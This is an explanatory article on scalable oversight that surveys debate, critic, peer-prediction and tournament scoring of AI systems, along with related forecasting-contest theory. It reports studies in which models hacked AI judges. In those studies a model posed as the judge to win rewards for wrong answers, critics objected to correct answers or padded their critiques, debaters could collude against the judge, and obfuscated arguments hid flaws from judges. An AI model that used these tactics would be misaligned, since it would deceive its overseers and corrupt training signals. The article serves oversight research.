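# Scoring AI systems against one another's outputs as a method of oversight

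## What it means to score AI systems against one another

Competitive scoring is a family of methods for supervising AI systems in which one system's score depends on another system's output. A critic may earn points for finding faults in another system's answer. Two systems may answer the same question while a judge picks the better answer, or a group of systems may grade each other's work. AI safety researchers study these methods because people ask AI systems for things they cannot check themselves, such as long proofs or large programs, and a rival system might find mistakes that a person would miss.

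The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) frames it as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

A school algebra problem shows the difficulty. A system is asked for the sum of all real solutions of √(x + 6) = x. It squares both sides, gets x² = x + 6, finds x = 3 and x = −2, and answers 1. The algebra after the squaring is correct, but −2 does not solve the original equation, because the square root of 4 is 2, not −2. Squaring introduced a false solution, and the right answer is 3. Most people can see this error once someone points it out, but that is harder when the same kind of error is on page forty of an argument they only half follow.

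### Rewards, model judges and RLAIF

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a key. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such tasks crisp. They call a task fuzzy when it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. On fuzzy tasks, the reward has to come from somebody's judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if those people cannot tell true answers from false ones, training produces models that merely sound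 truthful. A rater who overlooks a false solution rewards it as much as a correct one, and gives the highest reward to whichever write-up reads best. Bowkis and colleagues add that training for approval concentrates the remaining errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

Human ratings are also slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model read the question, the answer and some instructions and return a verdict. In the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton see no practical alternative for long tasks, where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). They expect each generation of models to supply the rewards for training the next. But *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reviews studies which found that some model judges favour an answer for its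 position or length, and some grade leniently.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, trains one model on another model's scores. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline in which an AI evaluator scores or compares answers, a reward model learns to predict those scores, and the model in training learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives Constitutional AI as an influential example. In that method, a model criticises and revises its own responses against a set of written principles. An AI evaluator then picks the better of two new responses, and its choices become the training signal. Simpler versions of RLAIF use the evaluator's verdict directly as the reward.

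In every version, the model gains as much from a judge's mistake in its favour as from a good answer. Judge hacking means getting high scores by exploiting such mistakes instead of answering well, and reward hacking is the wider term for exploiting flaws in any reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the DeepMind post, reports that a model in training learned to insert commentary posing as the judge and to declare problems flawed, while it collected high rewards for wrong answers. Training a model against its own verdicts has the same problem. It assumes that the verdicts track correctness, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail.

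### Four designs

Competitive scoring is meant to help the judge evaluate an AI system by using other systems of similar ability, which improve as that system does. There are four main ways to do this.

The simplest method shows a judge two answers and rewards the one the judge prefers. If one system answers 1 and the other answers 3, the judge knows that at least one is wrong. If both wrongly answer 1, the comparison can only reward the more attractive presentation. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge pairs of solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

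Alternatively, one system, the proposer, answers, and another, the critic, comments on the answer before the judge decides. If the question is to solve an equation, a good critic might write "put −2 back into the equation". Rewards vary considerably between versions. Kenton and colleagues use a constant-sum reward, so the critic loses whatever the proposer gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree, and both sides can win. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one likely fault and is rewarded only if an outside check confirms it. In *MADA-RL* (2026), critics read the other models' answers and then answer the question themselves, with the largest rewards for being right where the others were wrong.

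Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other systems' answers, without judging whether it is correct. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a version of this to language models. An "expert" model, which may be quite weak, estimates how likely a second system is to give its particular answer. The expert then reads the first system's answer and estimates again, and the first system's score is the improvement in the estimate. The expert is itself scored by a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest average score for stating its probabilities honestly. The reasoning is that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often predict the mistakes others will make. The expert can use a full solution that reaches 3 and explains why −2 drops out to predict the answers of both careful and careless systems. But because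 the method never checks −2 itself, it is less obvious that the correct solution will score higher if most of the systems share the mistake.

Tournaments let models set each other problems or grade each other's work. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) takes its format from sixteenth-century mathematical duels. Models write puzzles for one another, and the results feed an Elo rating like those used in chess. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) also uses challenges with verifiable answers. A model in such a duel might pose the square-root equation because rivals tend to omit the check. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model ranks all the models' answers, including its own, with names removed and the order randomised. Hiding the names prevents favouritism based on names, but a model that made the squaring mistake may well rank other answers containing it highly.

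### What a score can pay for

It is difficult to say what each of these designs rewards. A score may reward correct answers, or it may reward persuasive ones whether or not they are true. It may reward conformity, which *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) measures as a model's tendency to adopt a peer's earlier answer when the two disagree. Or it may reward contrarianism, where a model disagrees because doing so raises its score, whether or not the other output is wrong.

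A critic that objects to every answer can look skilled. If a critic attacks the wrong answer 1, it may have found the error, or it may attack everything. Showing it the correct answer 3 distinguishes the two cases, because a critic that attacks everything will then produce a spurious critique, an objection that persuades the judge but points to no real error. Such a critic is right exactly as often as the proposer is wrong, so its record looks excellent against a weak proposer.

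Designers sometimes instruct models to disagree. *RedDebate* (2025), a system for making model responses safer, includes a "devil" agent told to dispute the other agents' responses even when they are correct, to make the discussion more rigorous. *Free-MAD* (2025), a method for group discussion among models, encourages models to resist peer pressure because blind agreement spreads errors, but it warns that on simple tasks too much resistance becomes stubbornness and lowers accuracy.

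One contest can also reward different behaviour in different roles. Suppose the judge accepts or rejects the proposer's answer and the critic gains whatever the proposer loses. The proposer has a reason to be right, as long as right answers are easier to defend. The critic gains only from rejection, so it does no better by honestly confirming a correct answer than by objecting to it. Kenton and colleagues told one critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and told another to make the strongest case it could against the proposer. After training, the reward had led both to attack and nitpick in the same way, despite their different instructions.

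### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early version of this idea in Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*. He imagined an employer whose staff are much smarter than their boss. If the employer wants a chip layout, he can test the staff's designs and pay by results. If he wants them to design an AI that will act on its own in the world, testing fails, because an AI that served the staff's aims would still behave well whenever the employer was watching. The employer therefore has to understand the proposals and pay for the ones that seem clearly good, which rewards the staff for making proposals seem good whether or not they are.

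Christiano's remedy was to hire two teams. Team A tries to propose an idea that the employer will think is good, and team B tries to convince him that it isn't. Ideally, team B knows everything team A knows and can listen in on its thinking. Christiano expected team B to try any trick available, from emotional appeals and threats to claiming that the flaws are serious but too subtle to explain. He thought it would help to hold several rounds of rebuttal and to require that the flaws be significant. He also suggested allowing ties, in which the employer shelves the idea but pays team B nothing, so that team B can't win just by raising doubts.

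He was less sure how to reward team A. Rewarding it for plans that survive criticism gives it a reason to design plans whose faults team B cannot explain. So he preferred, if it could be made to work, to reward team A for plans that sound good at first hearing and let team B criticize them afterwards. The drawback is a long series of attractive but flawed proposals.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a more symmetrical, zero-sum contest. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends at a statement that the judge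 can assess and the opponent cannot overturn. A short debate can in principle settle a big question because it follows only one line of argument through a large tree of possible ones. The paper proves a version of this for an idealised judge.

Neither agent in this proposal has to lie, and both may give the same answer, whereas the job of Christiano's team B is to oppose. Later work often uses "debate" for the asymmetric proposer–critic game, which is closer to Christiano's two-team setup. Hopes about the symmetric debate do not automatically apply to that game.

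### Competition in training and competition over a finished answer

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. Once trained, the agents can answer without debating. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep the proposer's first response and discard the critic's output. In their view, the critic's honesty hardly matters in itself. They liken the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who argues the case whatever its merits, and they accept that it may lie. The proposer learns from the reward gap, which is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A critic that gets half the correct answers and nearly all the wrong ones rejected therefore still teaches the proposer to be correct.

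When AI systems compete over a finished answer, the models are fixed and the judge has to decide whether to believe the answer. A spurious critique does direct harm if it leads the judge to reject a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see a further risk in using debate this way with systems that are already somewhat misaligned, because the two sides could collude to fool the judge.

To test whether having an opponent helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst case of RLHF and assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a system to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, so their consultant defends the answer it chose itself. A finding that debate beats consultancy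 therefore depends on how the consultant's answer was chosen. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy. Some experiments add a judge who sees only the question and the candidate answers, which separates the effect of the arguments from what the judge already knew, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains.

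### Why lies might lose, and why objections might win anyway

The optimistic expectation rests on a central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must answer each challenge with another lie that fits the facts, while the honest side needs to find only one place where the lies don't fit. A proposer who insists on −2, for example, must eventually maintain that the square root of 4 is negative. If refutation is usually this easy, the proposer should learn to test its solutions before answering. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as one to test by experiment in each setting, and they list reasons it might fail, including that people may believe whatever they already want to.

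Pessimists expect critics to mislead the judge, because a critic has to persuade the judge and the truth is only one way to do so. The critic speaks after seeing the answer and can tailor its attack. For example, it might object to a correct answer of 3 by claiming that the solution "discards a valid root without justification", which is false but sounds expert. In early runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues saw critiques grow longer until the critic won almost every contest by exploiting the judge's preference for length. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the designer restricts the players. With a word limit, the critic still blustered in bold type and capitals, but the proposer kept its gains in accuracy, while a proposer trained without a critic lost them. The experiment therefore at least partly supports the optimists' view of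 the proposer, even though the critic behaved as the pessimists expected.

Much seems to depend on whether the judge tests an objection or only notes it. Elasky and colleagues, working with fixed models, found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tried to verify its objection instead of summarising it. "Put −2 back into the equation" gives a judge something to verify, unlike "The reasoning lacks rigour", which can be said of any solution.

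## What each payment rule rewards

An output's expected payment is the sum of its possible payments, each multiplied by its probability. Reinforcement learning should gradually favour the output with the highest expected payment. Real training may stop short of that output or find a loophole that the calculation left out, but the calculation still gives the direction of the incentive.

### Two systems answering the same question

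Suppose a system gives answer X a 60% chance of being right, Y 30% and Z 10%, and its rival has already answered X. A designer who wants correct answers wants the system to answer X too. Whether X also has the highest expected payment depends on how the rule uses the rival's answer.

A rule could give a system 1 point for a right answer and subtract 1 point if its rival is right. If the rival answers X, a system that also answers X always scores 0, because the two are right or wrong together. Answering Y scores −0.3 on average, because Y has a 0.3 chance of being right and X has a 0.6 chance. But if the rule gives 1 point only for being right where the rival is wrong, answering X always scores 0 and answering Y scores 0.3 on average.

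Splitting a prize among everyone who is right has a similar effect. If nine rivals have said X and the prize is 1, a tenth system that says X has a 60% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, for an expected reward of 0.06. Saying Y gives it a 30% chance of the whole prize, or 0.30. Even Z, which is 90% likely to be wrong, has an expected reward of 0.10.

| Payment rule | Say X | Say Y | Say Z |
|---|---|---|---|
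| Own accuracy minus the rival's | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Paid only if right where the rival is wrong | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Prize of 1 split among the correct, nine rivals on X | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The difference rule subtracts the same amount from every option, because the system cannot change the rival's part of the score, so the best option stays the same. Under the other two rules, the rivals' answers change how much a correct answer scores, so the system does better by giving an answer it considers less likely.

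A moderate bonus for being right when the rival is wrong is safer. Suppose every right answer earns 1, plus a bonus b if the rival is wrong. Then X earns 0.6 and Y earns 0.3 × (1 + b), so Y earns more only if b is more than 1. MADA-RL seems to use a rule of this kind, since it gives critics their largest rewards for being right where other models were wrong, so the size of its bonus matters.

If all ten systems have the same beliefs and compete for the split prize, they can settle into a pattern in which six say X, three say Y and one says Z. Each then earns 0.1 on average, and none would gain by switching. Counting all ten answers would reveal the probabilities the group actually assigns, but someone who consulted one system at random would have a 40% chance of getting an answer that all ten consider worse than X.

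### What a critic earns

A critic instead chooses whether to object to the proposer's answer or concede that it is right. To apply their constant-sum reward, Kenton and colleagues sample the judge's verdict eight times and reward the proposer with its share of the votes, so six votes out of eight earn the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the rewards added up to 0 instead of 1, the game would be zero-sum, but the same moves would earn the most.

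Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones after a concession, but only 50% and 10% after an objection. If the critic earns 1 point whenever the judge rejects the answer, objecting raises its expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5 when the answer is correct and from 0.4 to 0.9 when it is wrong. The critic should therefore object even when it is certain that the answer is correct. Conceding could earn more only if a bad objection made the judge trust the answer more. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the critic often conceded early on but rarely did so by the end.

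A designer could instead pay the critic 1 for a true objection, charge it c for a false one and pay nothing for silence. If the critic puts the chance of an error at p, objecting earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The critic should therefore object only when it is more than 50% sure of an error if c = 1, and more than 80% sure if c = 4. In the second case, a critic that is 70% sure will stay silent even though an error is likely.

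The right penalty also depends on how often the proposer is wrong. If the proposer is wrong 60% of the time and c = 1, a critic that objects to everything earns an average of 0.2 per question. With c = 4, it loses an average of 1 per question. A penalty large enough to discourage blind objections to a good proposer may therefore be too small early in training, when the proposer is still weak.

The designer could also have the critic state a probability q that the answer is wrong, and pay it by a proper scoring rule. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (q − x)², where x is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A critic that believes there is a 30% chance of an error earns 0.79 on average by reporting 30%, compared with 0.30 for reporting 100% and 0.70 for reporting 0%.

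The constant-sum rule requires only a judge's verdict. The other two require knowing whether the objection was true or whether the answer was wrong. If the judge's opinion is used instead, the c/(1 + c) threshold still holds, but p becomes the chance of persuading the judge. With c = 1, the critic then gains on average from any false objection that would fool the judge more than half the time.

This is a serious limitation because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a developer who had correct labels would train the proposer on them. The penalty rule is most useful where an objection is easier to check than the answer, as with the objection "put −2 back into the equation". Elasky and colleagues similarly describe the critic more as a way to falsify answers than as a second solver, and most of the gain in their experiments came from rejecting wrong answers.

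Another drawback of a proper scoring rule is that it rewards a number. From that number, the judge can learn how doubtful an answer is, but not where to look for the mistake. When Kenton and colleagues trained critics on ground-truth labels, the critics learned to classify solutions accurately but made slow progress at convincing the judge of the right verdict.

### Why a contrarian critic can still train a good proposer

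The always-objecting critic looks much better from the proposer's side. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction a of correct answers and a fraction b of wrong ones, and the proposer is right with probability P. The proposer's average reward is b + (a − b)P, so going from always wrong to always right raises it by a − b, the reward gap.

In the example above, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones when the critic doesn't object, a gap of 0.3. When the critic objects to every answer, the judge accepts 50% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.4. A proposer that improves from 60% to 80% correct gains 0.06 without the objections and 0.08 with them. The objections increase the reward for being correct, even though half of those made against correct answers succeed.

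The judge's verdicts can become less accurate at the same time. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. Without objections, the judge accepts 72 of the correct answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so it is right 80 times. With objections, it accepts 40 of the correct answers and rejects 18 of the wrong ones, so it is right 58 times. If only 20 of the 100 answers are correct, the same objections raise the number of right verdicts from 50 to 82. Unlike the reward gap, accuracy depends on the proportion of answers that are correct. Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is, since one that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time on the first set.

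For this reason, Kenton and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 perfect agreement. It is less sensitive to the mix of answers. On the set with 80 correct answers, it is about 0.33 without objections and 0.32 with them, so it barely reflects the 22-point fall in accuracy.

The reward gap is an average, so training can go wrong even when the gap is large. Suppose the judge, after hearing objections, accepts 55% of one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of all wrong answers, and 5% of the rest. It still accepts only 10% of wrong answers on average, but that one kind earns an average reward of 0.55, while a correct answer earns 0.5. As training goes on, the proposer should learn to give that kind of answer more often, until the gap closes and then reverses. One therefore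 needs to track the judge's performance throughout training, as Kenton and colleagues do, treating a falling Matthews coefficient as the sign of reward hacking.

### What forecasting contests show

People who compete to make the best forecast have the same incentive as the ten systems sharing a prize. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a large contest in which the closest forecast wins. A forecaster's expected payoff is the chance that her forecast is exactly right, divided by the density of rivals who would be right with her. Her beliefs about the outcome follow a bell curve that peaks at her honest forecast, so a small move away from it barely lowers her chance of being right. But rivals cluster around what everyone already knows, and moving away from them reduces the competition. She therefore does better by exaggerating her private information.

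Suppose, in this model, that a forecaster's private evidence is exactly as precise as the public information. An honest forecast weights the two equally, but in the contest's equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, private evidence gets a weight of about 0.62. If the public expects 2% growth and her own evidence points to 4%, her honest forecast is 3%, but the contest rewards her for saying about 3.24%. If there were no public information for forecasts to cluster around, honest forecasting would be an equilibrium. Language models trained on much the same text probably cluster too, so this distortion toward private evidence may matter for them.

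Concern for reputation has the opposite effect, encouraging forecasters to conform rather than be contrarian. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the market takes forecasts at face value, a forecaster who wants to look well informed should shift her forecast towards the public expectation.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically push her probabilities towards 0 or 1, which can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Two forecasters put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the forecaster who says 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has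 a 20% chance. If she says 0.95 instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80% and lowers her expected quadratic score by only about 0.02.

Real contestants do this. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, whose model won a 2017 contest on the data-science competition platform Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

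*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a contest with many questions can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. In its model, one forecaster knows that each of many coins has a 90% chance of landing a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she honestly says 90%, she wins when more than 70% of the coins land as expected, but if she says 70%, she wins when more than 60% do. She therefore has reason to hedge towards her weaker rivals to protect her lead, while a forecaster who is behind gains by taking risks. Scoring AI systems this way can push a strong system to conform to the others and a weak one to disagree with them.

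In some cases, asking more questions reduces the benefit of distorting forecasts. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfect forecaster in a pool of 30 competitors answering five questions. Honest forecasts put it in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. After about ten questions, distorting a single forecast gained much less.

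Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can make honesty strictly the best policy whatever the rivals report. They propose a lottery in which each of n forecasters has a chance of winning equal to 1/n, plus 1/n times the difference between her score and the average of the others' scores. The subtraction comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), and it does not weaken the incentive to be honest, for the same reason as in the difference rule above. Under this lottery, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects to win 50.5% of the time if she says 0.8, and 49.4% if she says 0.95.

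Those two figures also show how much the lottery leaves to chance. Witkowski and colleagues reduce the problem by holding a lottery for every event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the best forecaster almost always wins. But Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant competition that has used either kind of lottery, and think the randomness puts organisers off.

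Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the distortion on noise in the outcomes. If an event had a 5% chance and happened anyway, a forecaster who said 6% scores badly through bad luck. They prove that, under fairly broad assumptions, honesty can be an equilibrium in a deterministic contest that scores forecasts against the true probability. Nobody knows that probability, so they score each forecaster against the combination of other forecasts that best fits past outcomes. An AI judge's verdict is noisy too, and a noisier judge gives weak competitors more chances to win by luck.

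### Rewards for harming rivals

A competitor who cares about rank can also gain by making others do worse. Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University discusses this for tournaments where programs play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose one program has 50 points and its rival has 55, and the first can take 10 points from the rival by giving up 2 of its own. If points are worth money, it has no reason to do this. If only first place counts, it does, because it then wins 48 to 45.

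Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups. Programs play only against the other group, and the organisers rank them only within their own group, so no program gains by harming an opponent. However, each program faces about half as many opponents, which makes the ranking less reliable. The benefit also disappears if outsiders publish a combined ranking that people care about. With only two competitors, no such split is possible, and the contest is entirely zero-sum.

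Forecasters can harm rivals more quietly by keeping useful information to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen found that most of the ten leading forecasters on the platform Metaculus commented on fewer than a sixth of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster said they had learned it was better not to share. A forecaster could also make bad predictions from puppet accounts, which would improve any score measured against the average. The same problem could arise where AI systems grade one another's work and compete on the grades, since a harsh mark for a rival improves the grader's own position. Oesterheld notes that academic peer review has a similar problem, and that conferences can avoid it by not letting authors review papers they compete with.

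### When zero-sum competition removes a bad incentive

In most of the cases so far, competition has made honest reporting less rewarding, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case where it makes honest reporting more rewarding. Hudson is concerned that a prediction can change what people do, and so change the outcome being predicted.

Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the predictor says 90%, the patient gets extra care and probably survives, so the prediction scores badly. The predictor scores best by saying exactly 70%, which is as close to 90% as it can get without triggering extra care. The most accurate prediction therefore leaves these patients with a 90% risk of death instead of 20%.

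The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without, and choose the better option. But it can check only the prediction for the option it chooses. Hudson illustrates this problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Action 1 has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action 2 has a 25% chance. A single predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If it is honest, the decision maker picks action 1 and its average score is −0.69. If it falsely says that action 1 has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks action 2, and its average score improves to −0.56 because the outcome of action 2 is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the false prediction, because nobody tries action 1. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor can solve this problem if the decision maker always takes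 the action that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike.

Hudson's solution uses two or more predictors, each of which predicts the outcome of every action. Where they disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the more favourable prediction, then takes the action that looks best. Once the outcome is known, each predictor receives its score for that action minus the average score of the others.

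In the example, two honest predictors each average 0 whichever action the decision maker takes, so neither gains by steering the choice. If one falsely gives action 1 a 20% chance, the decision maker believes the other and takes action 1, and the false predictor loses about 0.22 on average to its honest rival. If both give the same false prediction, the decision maker takes action 2 and both earn 0. This shared falsehood is unstable, because either predictor could switch to the truth, get action 1 chosen and gain about 0.22 on average. A predictor that oversells action 2 by giving it a 60% chance gets it chosen, but then loses about 0.25 on average to a rival that said 25%.

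Believing the more favourable prediction matters because, if the decision maker believed the less favourable one, a single predictor could rule out the best action with a false warning that nobody would test.

The arrangement resembles a conditional prediction market, where traders bet on what would follow from each possible decision and only the bets on the chosen decision count. But organisers often subsidise such markets, in effect paying traders to improve on a starting price, which gives traders a reason to want the action whose starting price is furthest off. Hudson's predictors can only win from each other, so they have no such reason. A market would also normally give the decision maker a single combined price, whereas Hudson's decision maker believes the most favourable prediction.

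Hudson proves that only one kind of scoring rule can give predictors this incentive for honesty while treating all outcomes alike. It gives each predictor its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores, apart from a term that depends only on the rivals' predictions. Treating all outcomes alike is useful for AI oversight because the designer does not have to specify how good each outcome would be. An earlier method by Oesterheld and Conitzer has a single expert choose the action and pays it in proportion to the result, so the decision maker must put a value on results.

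Under Hudson's zero-sum rule, both predictors have the same job and are scored against the actual outcome, so one can beat the other only by being closer to the truth. A critic under a constant-sum rule is instead rewarded for persuading a judge to reject an answer. Hudson's rule also requires the outcome to become known, at least for the chosen action. It therefore suits forecasts better than long proofs that nobody can check, which are the kind of case peer prediction is meant for.

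The proof makes the strong assumption that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose one predictor understands action 1 better than its rival and expects to outscore it by 0.1 there, while the two are equally good on action 2. That predictor earns more if the decision maker takes action 1, so it again has an incentive to steer the decision. Under the proof's assumptions, predictors have no reason to misreport their predictions for actions that the decision maker will not take, but they have only a limited reason to make those predictions accurate. A predictor that is too far off can lose the comparison if a rival makes that action look attractive enough to be chosen.

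Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training made models' predictions more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, because the models had learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable choices. The decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so fastest when the two competing predictions came from slightly different versions of the same model. This is mildly encouraging about predictors that disagree, but both versions had learned from the same data, and Hudson leaves predictors with different information to future work.

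## What has been proved about debate before a limited judge

In the calculations so far, the judge's error rates were given. Theorists of debate instead try to design the contest so that a judge of limited ability reaches the right verdict when both sides play well.

### Alternating moves and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If a proposer gives it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. Adding a critic who replies to the proposer widens the range of questions the judge can settle, and so does each further exchange. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play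 lets the judge settle any question in PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go from a given position. The proof uses the fact that anyone can rewrite a PSPACE question as a formula that alternates "there is" and "for every", such as this one, where each letter stands for 0 or 1:

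There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which (x or y is 1) and (y and z differ).

The proposer claims the formula is true and picks the "there is" values, x and z. The critic claims it is false and picks the "for every" value, y. If the proposer opens with x = 0, the critic picks y = 0 and wins, because neither x nor y is 1. If the proposer opens with x = 1, it can answer either choice of y with the opposite z and win. The formula is true, so the proposer wins if it plays well. If the proposer had to choose z before the critic chose y, the formula would be false, and the critic would win by setting y equal to z.

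The judge checks only the three values the debaters chose. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the judge still checks only one sequence of 100 values.

Counting primes works the same way. If a proposer claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25, it might split the count into 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. The critic challenges the upper half, the proposer splits that count too, and after about seven halvings the proposer has to defend a single false claim, such as that 91 is prime. The judge only needs to add and to notice that 91 is 7 × 13, but the critic has to know at every stage which half contains the false count.

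Optimal play means that each side finds a winning move whenever one exists, however much computing that takes. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies, without error, a rule the theorist has chosen to suit each problem, whereas a human judge already has habits of judgement. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

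The judge may need to read very little of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of it for any question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer. For a million gates, the limit is about 23 bits.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in 2018, when language models could not yet debate usefully. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels and used it as the judge. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing six pixels in all. The judge chose the true digit for 88.9% of images. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

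Part of this gain comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. In another version, the judge chose among all ten, and the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed wrong. The judge was then right 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Honesty still had an advantage, but the setting favoured it because nobody could lie about a pixel. The players were search programs that tried thousands of continuations on the judge, so the experiment did not test whether training produces honest debaters.

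### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which both the debaters and the judges were people. They changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging. For example, they added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know what has been said since, so it is hard for the opponent to change its story later. But they found no rule that stopped what they call obfuscated arguments.

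Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Both debaters know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so they know one of the steps is wrong, but neither can tell which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If the judge checks ten steps at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are right.

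Now suppose that an honest debater defends a true conclusion with 1,000 correct steps, and a dishonest opponent says there must be an error somewhere. The judge hears the same exchange and again finds ten correct steps. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have even a 50% chance of finding the flaw in the dishonest argument.

Such arguments are easy to build. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is about 50% likely to be true if the debater's answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. The flaw is in the claim if the claim is false and in the implication otherwise, so an opponent who doesn't know whether the claim is true has to guess which half to attack. If the dishonest debater repeats this ten times, the opponent has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right every time.

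Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to feasibly factor. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but a dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge would probably see through this example, since factoring is notoriously hard. They were more worried that they could build obfuscated arguments for all of their physics questions, and that these looked much like honest ones.

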